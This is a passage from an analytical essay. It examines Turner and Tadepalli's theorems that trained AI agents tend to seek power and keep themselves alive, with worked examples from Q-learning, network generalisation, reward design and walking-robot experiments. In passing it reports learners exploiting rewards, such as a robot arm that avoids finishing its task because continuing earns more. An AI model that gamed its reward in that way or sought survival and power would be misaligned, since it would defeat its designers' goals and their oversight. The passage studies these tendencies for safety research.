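With only 10 training steps, the chance of missing the rewarded action rises to about 42%, so the agent learns the right action in 58% of runs and each wrong one in 21%. The agent learns poorly, but the symmetry still holds. It goes down in 58% of runs when the reward is on down and in 21% when the reward is elsewhere. The larger set, {up, right}, is still more likely than {down} in two of the three variants. With a single step, the policy repeats whatever action the agent tried, so {up, right} has a probability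 of 2/3 under every reward. The condition requires only that the learner's mistakes don't depend on the labels, so even a poor learner can meet it.

The equal starting estimates matter. Suppose that ε is 0.1, the estimate for down starts at 5, the others start at −100, and training lasts five steps. The agent goes down first in 90% of runs, whatever the rewards are, and usually has no time to find anything better. If ties are broken at random, it still learns to go down in about 68% of runs when the reward is on up or on right. All three variants therefore favour down, and the condition fails. With a hundred steps, the higher starting estimate would have little effect, because the agent would fail to try the rewarded action in less than 1% of runs.

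In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli analyse a similar learner on a five-armed bandit, a problem with five actions to choose from. A contains one action and B the other four. Training lasts 100 trials, again with a learning rate of 1. If one action has strictly the highest reward, the agent learns it with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^100. They treat this probability as close to 1, so swapping the reward of A's action with that of any action in B changes the learned policy accordingly. They conclude that at least four times as many variants favour B as favour A.

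The bound is about 92% for ε = 0.1 but only 22% for ε = 0.01. We don't need the approximation if all five estimates start equal and the agent breaks ties at random. The learner then treats the five actions identically, so relabelling the rewards relabels the learned policies, and the factor of four follows for any ε and any number of trials. The appendix also allows unequal starting estimates, and in that case the amount of exploration matters.

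### Outcomes that are hard to find

The symmetry breaks if some outcomes take longer to find. In Turner's second example, the agent has a trillion actions. Two of them lead right, and the others divide evenly between up and down. In 100 steps, the agent's chance of going right is at most about 2 in 10 billion. If the whole reward is moved to the right-hand state, the agent will almost certainly not find it, and will finish in the up state about as often as in the down state.

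Turner's inequality fails here by a wide margin. The agent nearly always goes down when down is rewarded, but almost never goes right when right is rewarded. How far the conclusion still holds depends on which sets we compare. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the learner takes the better of up and down, so it chooses from {down} in three variants and from {up, right} in three. The right-hand state no longer counts as a copy. If we compare {down} with {right} alone, the learner never chooses right.

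Tabular Q-learning that keeps exploring solves this in principle, because it will eventually try every action and learn an optimal policy, but with ε = 0.1 the agent would need around five trillion steps to try one of the two actions. Engineers can speed this up with reward shaping, which adds small bonuses for progress to lead the agent towards outcomes it wouldn't find by chance. Whether shaping restores the condition depends on whether it helps the swapped variants as much as the originals.

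Shaping is also sensitive to how the bonuses are set. One common method gives each state a score, called its potential, and adds a bonus when the agent moves to a state with a higher one. In theory, such bonuses leave the optimal policy unchanged, and adding the same constant to every potential should make no difference to an ideal agent. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested adding such a constant in Cart Pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With a constant of zero or less, the network learned faster and better than without shaping. With a positive constant, its performance stayed close to zero.

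Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a training process approaches a limit in which most variants favour B, then under fairly mild conditions the process already has the same tendency after some finite time. Value iteration, which approaches an optimal policy, would then produce the tendency after finitely many rounds, and the effects of random starting values would fade.

This holds for a single orbit without ties because the orbit has finitely many variants and the limit strictly favours A or B in each one, so after enough time the process favours the same side as the limit in each one. The argument can fail when there are ties, because a process whose limit is an even split for every variant can still favour A slightly at every finite time. There may also be no single finite time that works for all orbits, since two outcomes whose rewards differ by a billionth may take longer to tell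 apart than two that differ by ten. The mild conditions would have to deal with both problems. Even then, the required time could be too long to be useful in practice, as it is for the agent with a trillion actions.

### Networks that generalise

A training process meets the condition with equality if relabelling the reward relabels the distribution of trained policies in the same way. The small table has this property because each action has its own entry, and learning about one entry doesn't change the others. That independence also limits how useful tables are. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a tabular policy has no direct way to generalise beyond its training data, which is one reason engineers usually use a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network.

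A network shares its parameters across all situations, so when training changes its behaviour on one screen of a game, its behaviour on similar screens changes too. Relabelling the outcomes changes which screens have which rewards, but not which screens look alike. Suppose a hundred cells of a grid have different rewards that increase towards the left. A network may learn "go left" from a few episodes. If we shuffle the same hundred rewards among the cells, there is no longer a pattern to learn, and the network has to learn the cells more or less one by one. A tabular learner has to do that in both cases.

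Nearly all shufflings of a hundred numbers look like noise, so most variants in the orbit are the kind that a network learns worst. When the network fails to learn a variant, what it does depends on its initial behaviour and whatever it did learn. If that initial behaviour leads to the smaller set, as when the untrained Pac-Man walks into the ghost, most variants may favour the smaller set.

The missing symmetry is called equivariance. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, call a learning algorithm equivariant under a group of transformations if transforming all the inputs, in training and in testing, leaves its predictions unchanged. For randomised algorithms, the distribution of predictions must stay the same. In a fully connected network, every input feeds into every unit of the first layer. Training such a network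 by ordinary stochastic gradient descent from independent Gaussian starting weights is equivariant under all rotations of the input. Training the same network with the optimiser Adam is equivariant under permutations of the input coordinates but not under rotations in general.

The proof compares, step by step, two runs of gradient descent on the same data, one of which uses rotated coordinates. Each update gives both runs the same weights up to that rotation. If the starting weights are also equally likely in either coordinate system, the final predictions have the same distribution. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, don't have this symmetry because the filter depends on which pixels are neighbours.

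These permutations rearrange input coordinates, such as pixels, while the retargetability condition concerns permutations of outcomes. The two match if the network receives a separate input for every state, set to 1 for the current state and 0 for the rest. The step-by-step argument should then apply to reinforcement learning too, if the swap also leaves the layout of the environment unchanged and the output units start out alike. But if the agent sees the screen, swapping death with the cherry exchanges two whole screens, and usually no rearrangement of pixels exchanges those two while leaving all the other screens unchanged.

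Equivariance can also make an algorithm need many more training examples. Li and colleagues analyse the task of telling whether two white pixels on a line of d pixels are adjacent or have a gap of one between them. Any permutation-equivariant algorithm needs at least d/10 examples (100 for a line of 1,000 pixels) to bring its error down to 1/8 with probability 7/8. A small convolutional network that fits its training data needs at most five examples to make no errors, with the same probability and for any d. The equivariant algorithm needs more because it would have to do equally well if someone had scrambled the pixels, so it can't use the fact that some of them are neighbours.

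The same trade-off should apply to rewards. A training process that is perfectly symmetric under relabelling must learn a scrambled reward as quickly as an orderly one, so it can't benefit from the order. Useful networks work well partly because they lack this symmetry. Turner's inequality is therefore unlikely to hold exactly in deep reinforcement learning, except for swaps under which both the network and the environment are symmetric, such as a mirror reflection.

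A preference for simple policies is one candidate to replace the symmetry. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studies an idealised Bayesian learner that trades a policy's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return, against its complexity. The paper measures complexity by the local learning coefficient, which depends on the shape of the regret function around the policy's weights. After n trajectories, the learner favours policies for which n × regret + complexity × log n is small. Suppose the better of two policies has a regret lower by 0.1 and a complexity higher by 20. The learner prefers the simpler one until about 1,460 trajectories. If the regret is lower by only 0.01, the switch comes at about 19,800. So if a simple policy reaches A and only a complex one reaches its copy, a training run of intermediate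 length can produce the simple policy but not the complex one.

Elliott and colleagues looked for such switches in a real network that controlled a mouse in an open 11-by-11 grid and was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. In one setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The network first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if possible, and only later to go straight to the cheese. Its estimated complexity rose sharply at each transition. The exact relation between the idealised learner and gradient descent is an open problem, but moving the cheese can't redirect a mouse from the first stage.

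Uneven training data can have a similar effect. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, gives a toy example with two situations, each with its own best action. If both situations are equally common, training preserves the symmetry and the policy learns to take the best action in each. If one is more common, the policy can take that situation's best action in both for a long time, even though it would earn more reward by choosing the best action for each.

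None of this rules out the published condition, which a network can still meet if it learns the swapped reward somewhat less reliably.

### Learning by imitation

Imitation learning trains a network to copy recorded behaviour, such as the moves of human players. It doesn't take a reward function as an input, so changing the reward doesn't change what the network learns. If the recorded players walk into the ghost, the trained network is in effect the rule that always goes to the ghost. If they survive, the agent favours survival under every variant of the reward, and the definition holds trivially. The agent survives because the players did, regardless of how many outcomes are available.

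We can redirect an imitator by changing the recordings, so a network that copies faithfully could meet the condition if we treat the recordings as the parameter. But the theorem would then be about most relabellings of the recordings, and people don't produce recordings by swapping outcomes at random; they choose the outcomes, and the imitator copies those choices.

Turner counts this in favour of imitation, because it biases the agent towards the behaviour in its training data and away from strange outcomes that it could reach only with a lot of power. But imitation also narrows the range of things the agent can learn to do. As Turner points out, it can be hard to get even a perfect imitator to do a backflip if you can't do one yourself.

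Language models first learn to continue human text, which is a form of imitation, and then often go through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes the reward an input again, but it starts from a policy that already strongly favours some behaviour. Behaviour that is very rare in the text starts with a very low probability, so the model may hardly ever try it, much as the agent with a trillion actions hardly ever goes right. How far a reward can redirect the model therefore depends on how much of the earlier training reinforcement learning can undo.

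## Does the argument survive when rewards are the ones people write?

Nobody would write most of the reward variants that a network would struggle to learn. Engineers reward a football program for touchdowns and a robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube. Such rewards have few parameters and usually give similar states similar scores. If the rewards were randomly shuffled among states, one arrangement of football players might be worth a hundred points and an almost identical one nothing. The counts in the theorems include these shuffled rewards along with the sensible ones.

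The criterion in Turner's 2021 post applies to a set of rewards that is closed under permutation, meaning that every permuted version of a reward in the set is also in the set. A commenter called this a central assumption and pointed out that people tend to write "natural" functions, which are mostly continuous and depend on a few parameters. The commenter expected the basic argument to hold for most such functions, but wasn't sure how far. Turner replied that he had meant to cover this by listing as a limitation that his results ignore how people express rewards in practice. In a follow-up post in 2022, he called the assumption unrealistic and tried to do without it.

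### Two rooms

In a simple example, an agent moves on a grid with 3 rows and 8 columns. A wall after the second column separates a small room on the left (6 cells) from a large room on the right (18 cells), and the agent can only pass between them through one gap in the wall. The agent starts in the small room, has time to reach any cell, and receives a reward only for the cell where the episode ends. We assume that training reliably produces a policy that ends on a cell with the highest reward.

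Someone might write a reward equal to minus the distance from a chosen cell, where distance is the number of rows plus the number of columns between two cells, ignoring the wall. Only the chosen cell has the top reward, zero. If we shuffle the 24 rewards in every possible way, the zero lands in the large room in 18 out of every 24 variants, so three quarters of them send the agent through the gap, wherever the chosen cell was. The theorem guarantees the same three-to-one ratio, because the large room contains three copies of the small one.

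If we allow only rewards that rise or fall with distance from a chosen cell, the count depends on the direction and on which cells people choose:

| Rewards in the set | Favour the large room | Favour the small room |
|---|---|---|
| Every shuffling of one "be near" reward | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| "Be near the chosen cell", any cell | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| "Be far from the chosen cell", any cell | 12 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
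| "Be near the chosen cell", small room only | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| "Be far from the chosen cell", small room only | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The third row splits evenly because the farthest cell is always in an end column. The agent ends in column 8 if the chosen cell is in columns 1 to 4, and in column 1 otherwise. The rooms and the training are the same throughout the table, so the share that favours the large room ranges from none to all solely because of the choice of rewards.

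### Counting only the permitted rewards

The published theorem can apply to a restricted set of rewards, because Turner and Tadepalli count only the permitted variants in each orbit. Their second condition then requires each permutation to turn every permitted reward that favours the smaller set into another permitted reward.

This requirement is weaker than closure because it applies only to rewards that favour the smaller set. A reward that favours the larger set can have any number of forbidden variants without violating it. Turner notes that the requirement becomes easier to meet if designers can write more rewards that favour the larger set, and harder if they can write more that favour the smaller one.

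In the grid, exchanging the rewards of two cells usually produces a reward that is no longer a distance reward, so most of the permutations behind the three-to-one guarantee are unavailable. Reflecting the grid from left to right still works. A "be near" reward centred in column 1 moves to column 8, and one centred in column 2 moves to column 7. Both reflected rewards are permitted and favour the large room.

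This weakens the guarantee. The only permitted variants of a distance reward centred in column 1 are those centred on its mirror images, half of which are in column 8. That orbit therefore splits evenly, and the theorem can guarantee no more than a one-to-one ratio. The total of 18 to 6 is higher because the rewards centred in columns 3 to 6, and all their permitted variants, favour the large room. A guarantee that must hold for every orbit does not reflect this surplus.

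If designers choose targets only in the small room, the reflection leads outside the permitted set and the theorem doesn't apply. Nor should it, since all six "be near" rewards then keep the agent where it is. But to find this out, we had to list the permitted rewards exactly and look for symmetries among them. That is easy for 24 cells, but nobody has such a list for the rewards engineers might write for a household robot.

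### Shuffling the weights of features

Turner's 2022 post starts from the way people build rewards. A feature is a number computed from the state, such as the amount of gold the agent holds. The reward is a weighted sum of features,

R(s) = α₁f₁(s) + α₂f₂(s) + … + αₖfₖ(s),

and we permute the k weights instead of the rewards of all the states. If one reward gives 5 points per sword and 2 per key, its variant gives 2 per sword and 5 per key. Both are rewards that someone might write. The variant is also as orderly as the original, so a network has no general reason to find it harder to learn, although swords may still be harder to reach than keys. Turner and Tadepalli use this method for the video game Montezuma's Revenge, with one weight for each kind of item.

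Describing rewards by features can strengthen the tendency. In one of Turner's examples, an agent that goes left can end on a triangle or a blank square, while an agent that goes right can end on a circle, a star or a blank square. If we permute the rewards of individual squares, the three endings on the right can hold only one copy of the two on the left, so the guarantee is that going right is at least as good as going left for at least half of the variants. Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape under the agent. Both sides offer a blank square, but the right also offers two shapes and the left only one, so going right is at least as good for at least two thirds of the variants.

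Other features weaken the argument. If the only features are "the agent is dead" and "the agent is alive", swapping the two weights gives a ratio of one to one, even in a game with a thousand ways to be alive and one way to be dead.

We can also treat each distance in the grid as a feature and let the designer attach any number to it. If the chosen cell is in the middle of the leftmost column, the distances run from 0 to 8. Distances 0 and 1 occur only in the small room, 3 to 8 only in the large room, and 2 in both. If the designer assigns nine different numbers, the large room wins in six ninths of the variants, the small room wins in two ninths, and the rest are ties. If we move the chosen cell to the middle of column 4, the distances run from 0 to 5, and every distance in the small room also occurs in the large one. The small room then never wins, but half of the variants are ties.

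The method requires the features to fit the layout of the environment. Relabeling the states and then reading off the features should give the same result as reading off the features and then exchanging their names. The shapes meet this requirement. Moving from the triangle square to the circle square and reading the shape gives "circle", and so does reading "triangle" and exchanging the two names.

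Coordinates can fail the test because permutations can move weights between features but can't change a weight's sign. In another of Turner's small grids, going left leads to the points (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). Each side has two points, but exchanging the x and y labels never turns a left-hand point into a right-hand one. If both weights are −1, the left side is better, and swapping them changes nothing, so the only variant in that orbit favours the left.

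Turner applies the same reasoning to the strategy game StarCraft II in a thought experiment. The reward is a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds at the end, and the opponent's policy is fixed. If all the weights are zero, the network learns nothing and soon loses. If they are all negative, it learns to throw its resources away, and after that the reward gives it no reason to prefer winning to losing. If at least one weight is positive, Turner expects the agent to gather as much of that resource as it can, which requires surviving. Shuffling the weights never removes the positive one, so every variant in that orbit gives the agent a reason to survive.

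A commenter doubted the case with negative weights. If the agent started with a large stock and the opponent could stop it from spending, it might have to defeat the opponent before it could get rid of anything. Turner agreed that this could happen in other games, but in ordinary StarCraft the agent starts with little and can quickly spend it. So even with a short list of features whose signs are known, the answer depends on the particular game.

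Turner is optimistic that people can express enough different objectives for the closure condition to hold where it matters. That may be true of rewards for collecting things, since engineers often adjust the weights of different items by hand. The claim is less convincing when engineers care about one feature more than all the others. A company might consider many weights for a delivery robot's speed and battery use, but never consider giving "delivered the parcel" the weight it had planned for "saved battery".

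### Weighting rewards by their probability

A count gives every reward in the set the same weight. We could instead use a probability distribution over the rewards that designers might write, which would turn "most variants" into the chance of an event. In the grid with "be near" rewards, the agent goes through the gap if the designer's target is in the large room, so the distribution alone gives the chance that it goes through, without the theorem. If designers choose a target in the small room 90% of the time, that chance is 10%, even though the large room has three times as many cells.

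Turner and Tadepalli keep the theorem by permuting the distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Suppose a designer rewards only one Pac-Man outcome, choosing death with probability 0.6, the cherry with 0.3 and the apple with 0.1. If the agent reliably reaches the rewarded outcome, death is more likely than survival. But there are six ways to assign these probabilities to the outcomes, and survival is more likely in the four where death doesn't get the 0.6. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for maximisers, satisficers and several other rules, the factor of n holds for the variants of any distribution as it does for the variants of a single reward.

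The original objection still applies when the starting distribution puts all its weight on smooth rewards. Permuting the distribution moves that weight to scrambled rewards, so most distributions in its orbit describe designers who write noise. The closure problem that arose for rewards now arises for beliefs about rewards.

Another proposal is to give simpler rewards more weight. A simplicity prior gives a reward function the weight 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A commenter on a related post argued that the theorem would still roughly hold under this prior. The reasoning was that if a reward favours the smaller set, a short additional program can permute it, so each of its N variants that favour the larger set should be only slightly more complex.

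Another participant found the gap. It takes about log₂ N bits to say which of the N variants we mean, which divides the weight of each one by N and cancels the advantage of having N of them. The program must also find permutations that work, and for that it needs a description of the environment. If this takes K more bits, the N variants together are guaranteed only

N × 2^(−(L + log₂ N + K)) = 2^(−K) × 2^(−L),

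or 2^(−K) times the weight of the original. For K = 100, that is about one part in 10^30. The variants might have more weight than this, because some may have shorter descriptions of their own, but the argument doesn't show it. The first participant withdrew the claim.

A better choice of prior probably can't remove the need to know something about the designers. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar view by a different method, formalising power-seeking in decision theory. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim may have limited predictive use, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals.

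### What counts as a state

The number of variants also depends on how we divide the world into states. In *MDPs are not subjective* (MDP stands for Markov decision process), Turner discusses two versions of this objection. In one version, a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, no two histories lead to the same state, so the diagram of possible futures becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, and all states have the same power. In the other version, Pac-Man's death is secretly "5 googolplex" different endings that look the same to us. Most rewards would then make it optimal to die.

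Turner replies that we can't choose the states as we like. A policy network receives certain inputs, such as the game screen, and produces certain actions. In a fully observable game, the encodings of these inputs and actions, together with the rules, fix the model. The claim about the googolplex endings is then a false claim about what the network receives. It also implies that someone could write rewards that distinguish between all those deaths.

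This answers the objection that the count is arbitrary for a given agent, but engineers still choose the agent's inputs, and different choices can give different counts for the same game. Suppose the screen shown after death includes the score, and Pac-Man can choose among five scores before he dies, while each of the two fruits has only one final screen. If the seven screens have seven different rewards, death is best in five sevenths of the variants. When a commenter raised a related point, Turner answered that the model doesn't have to be unique, because the prediction is about the agents people actually build.

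What the reward can depend on matters even more than the list of states. Turner has an example with a camera image of four pixels. The agent flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 on the first step, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on the image. If it flips pixel 2, it stays in control. The table compares these two first moves for an agent that picks the best outcome it can reach:

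| The reward depends on | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Guaranteed ratio for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final image and whether the agent is alive | 1 | 8 | 8 to 1 |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 4^49, about 3 × 10^29 | about 3 × 10^29 to 1 |
| The sequence of images and the agent's actions | 4^49 | 4^49 | 1 to 1 |

(Turner counts 16 final images in the first case, but 50 single flips can reach only the half with the right parity.) In the last case, a dead agent still has 4^49 ways to choose its remaining actions, and a reward can prefer any of them. For every reward that favours survival, swapping the two sets of histories gives a reward that favours death.

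The commenter who had proposed the blog thought this proved too much, because we could add a log of actions to any environment without affecting anything else in it, and it would be odd if that removed agents' reasons to survive. Turner answered that rewards written for the original environment ignore the log, and that the original tendency returns if we carry over only those rewards. The even split appears when we add the enormous number of rewards that depend on the log. He also pointed out that the log has to keep recording the choices of an agent that has been blown up, whereas a destroyed robot can no longer affect a security camera's recording.

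For a training process, an unused log makes no difference if the network doesn't receive it and the reward doesn't depend on it. Engineers can read the network's inputs and the reward's features from the code before training starts. But the count also depends on the range of weights they would have been willing to give those features, which isn't in the code.

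## What does it say about simulated robots learning to walk?

The reward for a walking robot usually has only a few terms, so it is easy to change what the robot should do and see whether its learned behavior changes to match. Turner's 2021 post illustrates his criterion with an agent that controls a body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agent's reward is its x-coordinate, so it learns to travel along the x-axis. If the reward is the y-coordinate instead, Turner expects training to produce policies that travel along the y-axis, with almost perfect symmetry between the two cases.

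The new reward changes the direction of travel, but the robot still has to stay upright and keep moving. Although neither reward has a term for balance, a robot that topples at the start gets neither a high x nor a high y. If training works for both rewards, both policies pass through the same kind of states, in which the robot is upright and moving.

The robot's body determines how exact the symmetry can be. Flat ground is the same in every direction, so for a robot with four identical legs at right angles, walking along x and walking along y are equally hard. A humanoid that starts facing along x has to turn or sidestep to go along y. Some standard walkers move only in a vertical plane, so the only new direction to try is backwards, which is harder because their legs are built for going forwards.

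### Eight directions and a fall

The theorem requires a definite list of outcomes. Suppose a robot ends each episode either far from the start in one of eight compass directions or fallen near it. Let A be the fall and B the eight directions, so that B contains eight copies of A.

These figures are illustrative, not measurements. When the fall has the highest reward, training produces a robot that falls in 99% of runs. When one of the directions has the highest reward, the robot goes that way in 70% of runs and, in the worst case, falls in the other 30%.

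Turner's 2021 inequality fails for all eight swaps, because 70% is less than 99%. This would be hard to avoid with any real robot, because a robot can fall over without any training.

The published condition still holds, because it only requires the comparison between A and B to flip. If we swap the top reward, given for falling, with the reward for going north, the robot goes north in 70% of runs and falls in 30%, so B becomes more likely. The eight swaps all produce different variants, because each gives the highest reward to a different direction. The theorem therefore guarantees a ratio of eight to one. If all nine rewards are different, they can be arranged in 362,880 ways, of which 40,320 favour falling and 322,560 favour walking.

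We can't infer much from that ratio about how often robots fall. If we pick one of the nine outcomes at random, give it the highest reward and train once, the chance of a fall is (0.99 + 8 × 0.30)/9, or about 38%. Each direction has a chance of about 8%, so falling is nearly five times as common as going north, even though eight ninths of the variants favour walking.

The published condition also fails if the robot usually falls whatever the reward is. Suppose it goes in the rewarded direction in only 40% of runs and falls in the other 60%. Falling is then more likely than walking for all nine choices of the best outcome, and no swap changes that. But failing to follow the reward is harmless here if the robot stays on its feet. If it goes the right way in 40% of runs, walks in another direction in 30% and falls in 30%, walking is still more common than falling, by 70% to 30%.

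Suppose the robot learns to walk in the five directions that don't involve going backwards, but usually falls when rewarded for one of the three that do. Walking is then more likely than falling for five of the nine choices of best outcome, and falling is more likely for the other four. One permutation can still turn all four into cases where the robot walks, but too few walking cases are left for a second, so the guarantee drops from 8:1 to 1:1. If a fourth direction is also too hard, falling is more likely for five of the nine choices and the condition fails.

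The answer can also change during a single training run. At first the robot falls under every reward. Once it has learned to balance and walk, most of the variants come to favour walking. So for a robot like this one, the convergence appears as the robot becomes more competent, and we wouldn't expect it in the first few thousand steps.

### Left and right

The calculation gave all eight directions the same 70%. Equal figures are more plausible if training preserves the body's symmetry. For a robot whose left and right halves match, walking ahead and to the left should be as easy to learn as walking ahead and to the right. A mirror reflection pairs six of the eight directions this way and leaves straight ahead and straight back unchanged.

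No symmetry of the robot's body exchanges walking with falling, though. Reflections and rotations can make the directions equally hard to walk in, but they can't make walking in any direction as easy as falling over. So even a training process that respected every symmetry of the robot would still need the published condition for the important swap, between walking and falling.

"Symmetric" can describe a gait, a policy or a training process. In a symmetric gait, the left and right legs make the same movements half a cycle apart. A symmetric policy responds to a mirrored situation with the mirrored action. A symmetric training process is equally likely to produce a policy and its mirror image, which is the kind of symmetry the retargetability argument requires here. The training process can be symmetric even if every gait is lopsided. For example, every run might produce a robot with a limp,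 on the left leg in half the runs and on the right leg in the other half.

Abdolhosseini, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Symmetric Locomotion*, studied the gaits and policies. They compared ordinary training with four ways of encouraging symmetry:

- adding a mirrored copy of everything the robot experiences to the training data;
- penalising the policy when its actions in mirrored situations don't match;
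- learning half of the gait cycle and mirroring it for the other half;
- using a network that is symmetric by construction.

They ran each method five times on each of four tasks. In Walker2D, a flat figure walks as far forward as it can. In Walker3D, a three-dimensional figure walks to targets placed at random in front of it. In Stepper, the same figure crosses a series of blocks at varying heights. In the last task, a simulated version of the two-legged robot Cassie imitates a recorded walk.

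Ordinary training produced lopsided gaits. One of the paper's measures compares the positions and velocities of matching left and right joints, with zero meaning a perfect match. Ordinary training scored 1.06 on Walker2D and 2.16 on Walker3D, while the best of the four methods scored 0.16 and 0.19. A second measure compares how hard the two legs work, and it sometimes changed in the opposite direction. On Cassie, the penalty method improved the joint measure from 0.49 to 0.31 but worsened the effort measure from 9.27 to 15.72.

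A symmetric policy doesn't guarantee a symmetric gait either. A robot that starts with its left foot in front may keep it there, and under the same policy it would keep its right foot in front if it had started that way. If the robot starts in a perfectly symmetric posture, a symmetric policy moves both legs alike, so the posture stays symmetric and the robot can do little but hop. Abdolhosseini and colleagues usually avoided this by adding random noise to the starting pose.

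Their scores don't show whether training favours one side, because neither measure records which leg does more of the work. Five runs per method would also be too few to distinguish a bias toward one side from chance. The results do show that a symmetric body and a symmetric task are not enough to give each robot a symmetric walk.

Symmetry didn't consistently speed up learning either. On Walker3D, ordinary training ended with a higher return than any of the four symmetry methods. On Stepper, ordinary training failed in all five runs, and the robot usually paused at the start or fell after a step or two. The robots that paused had learned to stay up even though the reward had failed to get them moving, which illustrates a kind of convergence that doesn't depend on retargeting.

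Later work is more positive about symmetry's effect on learning speed. *Beyond Topology* (2025), which builds symmetry into a policy for legged robots, reports in its survey of earlier work that symmetry helps robots learn faster and from less experience. It adds that mirrored data and shaped rewards make a policy only approximately symmetric, whereas a symmetric architecture enforces symmetry strictly. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) uses a symmetric architecture for humanoids. Engineers still build symmetry in by hand, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't reliably produce it.

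### When a fall ends the episode

Staying upright is useful because a fallen robot can't travel. The simulation's rules often add a second reason, since in many walking tasks a fall ends the episode and the robot collects no more rewards. Whether this lowers or raises its total reward depends on whether the rewards it misses would have added up to a positive or negative number.

Suppose an episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps, and each step gives a reward of +1. A robot that falls at step 10 collects 10, and one that stays up collects 1,000. If each step gives −1 instead, the totals are −10 and −1,000, so the best policy is to fall as soon as possible. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals shrink to about 9.6 and 100 in magnitude, but the conclusion is the same.

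Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step can therefore change which policy is best when episodes can end early. Suppose a walker earns 2 points a step, and 3 is subtracted from the reward at every step. If all episodes last 1,000 steps, every policy loses the same 3,000 points and the ranking of policies doesn't change. If a fall ends the episode, the walker loses a point for every step it stays up, so it scores higher by falling early.

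The hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that appears in many benchmarks, shows how a typical task handles this. In the widely used D4RL collection of tasks and recordings, an episode ends if the hopper gets too low, tilts too far or moves any joint too fast. At each step its reward is

1 (for being alive) + forward speed − 0.001 × (size of the torques)².

The first term is a survival bonus. A hopper that stays upright for 1,000 steps without moving forward collects almost 1,000 points if it uses little torque at its joints.

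The bonus makes the hopper poor evidence for instrumental convergence, because it rewards staying up directly, whatever the robot's other goals. If we trained a hundred hoppers on different targets and they all kept their balance, the shared bonus could explain the result. A better test would leave out the bonus, let the episode continue after a fall, and reward only the direction of travel. A robot that still kept its balance would be doing so because it has to be upright to get anywhere. Half-cheetah, another D4RL task, comes close to this test. Its episodes always last 1,000 steps, and its reward is forward speed minus a penalty for torque. But a half-cheetah doesn't have to stay on its feet, because the reward doesn't penalize sliding forward on its back.

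Ending the episode when the robot falls can also produce the one reward function in an orbit that favours falling. Suppose that a robot can hold any of 100 upright postures, each with a reward of −1 per step, and that a fallen robot stays down and gets 0 forever. Moving the single zero among these 101 states gives 101 variants of the reward function. In the 100 variants where an upright posture gets the zero, a patient robot does best to take up that posture and keep it. The robot does best to fall only when the fallen state gets the zero, and an engineer who penalizes every step and lets a fall end the episode has written that variant.

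Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found that this problem affects adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell an expert's actions from the learner's. The learner gets a reward for actions that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. One common reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that an action came from the expert. Regardless of what the expert was doing, this reward is never negative, so it works as a survival bonus, while another common reward, log D, is never positive, so it works as a penalty for every step.

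To test the bonus alone, they froze an untrained discriminator so that D was always 0.5. Every action then had the same positive reward, and the learner saw no expert data. On the hopper task it still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and better than a network that copied the expert's recorded actions. A hopper would collect roughly the same score by staying up for the whole episode without travelling, so the learner may have learned little more than how not to fall.

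The effect reverses in a task that ends when the goal is reached. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A learner can instead return to the first state once before finishing, and collect the reward for the first move twice. With the paper's discriminator values and discount of 0.99, this detour earns about 37% more reward than the expert's route. A simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible had the same problem. With the positive reward, it failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations, because continuing the episode brought more reward and reaching the block would have ended it.

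A third type of reward, which can be positive or negative, often causes the opposite failure early in training. An untrained learner is easy to tell apart from an expert, so its rewards are mostly negative at first, and it learns to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. The paper addresses this by having the discriminator learn a reward for the final state too, based on whether the expert's episodes ended there, rather than assuming that everything after the end is worth zero. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned the task.

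In all these cases, different tasks lead to the same behaviour because of the rewards and the stopping rule, not the environment's physics. Whoever chooses those two things can make robots with unrelated tasks all prolong their episodes, or all cut them short.

### The right behaviour from the wrong reward

Robots can also converge because the reward has little influence on what they learn. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. Each recorded step comes with a reward, which an imitator would not receive. The researchers replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1.

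They trained around 16,000 agents with several algorithms, including ATAC, PSPI and CQL. Most of the final results are averages over ten runs, with 50 test episodes per run. The table gives the average number of steps before a fall, up to the limit of 1,000, for the hopper and a two-legged walker.

| Recordings | Algorithm | Steps in the recordings | True reward | Zeros | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
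| Hopper, moderately good policy | ATAC | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, random actions | ATAC | 22 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Hopper, mixture of policies | PSPI | 197 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 996 | 1,000 |
| Walker, moderately good policy | ATAC | 840 | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
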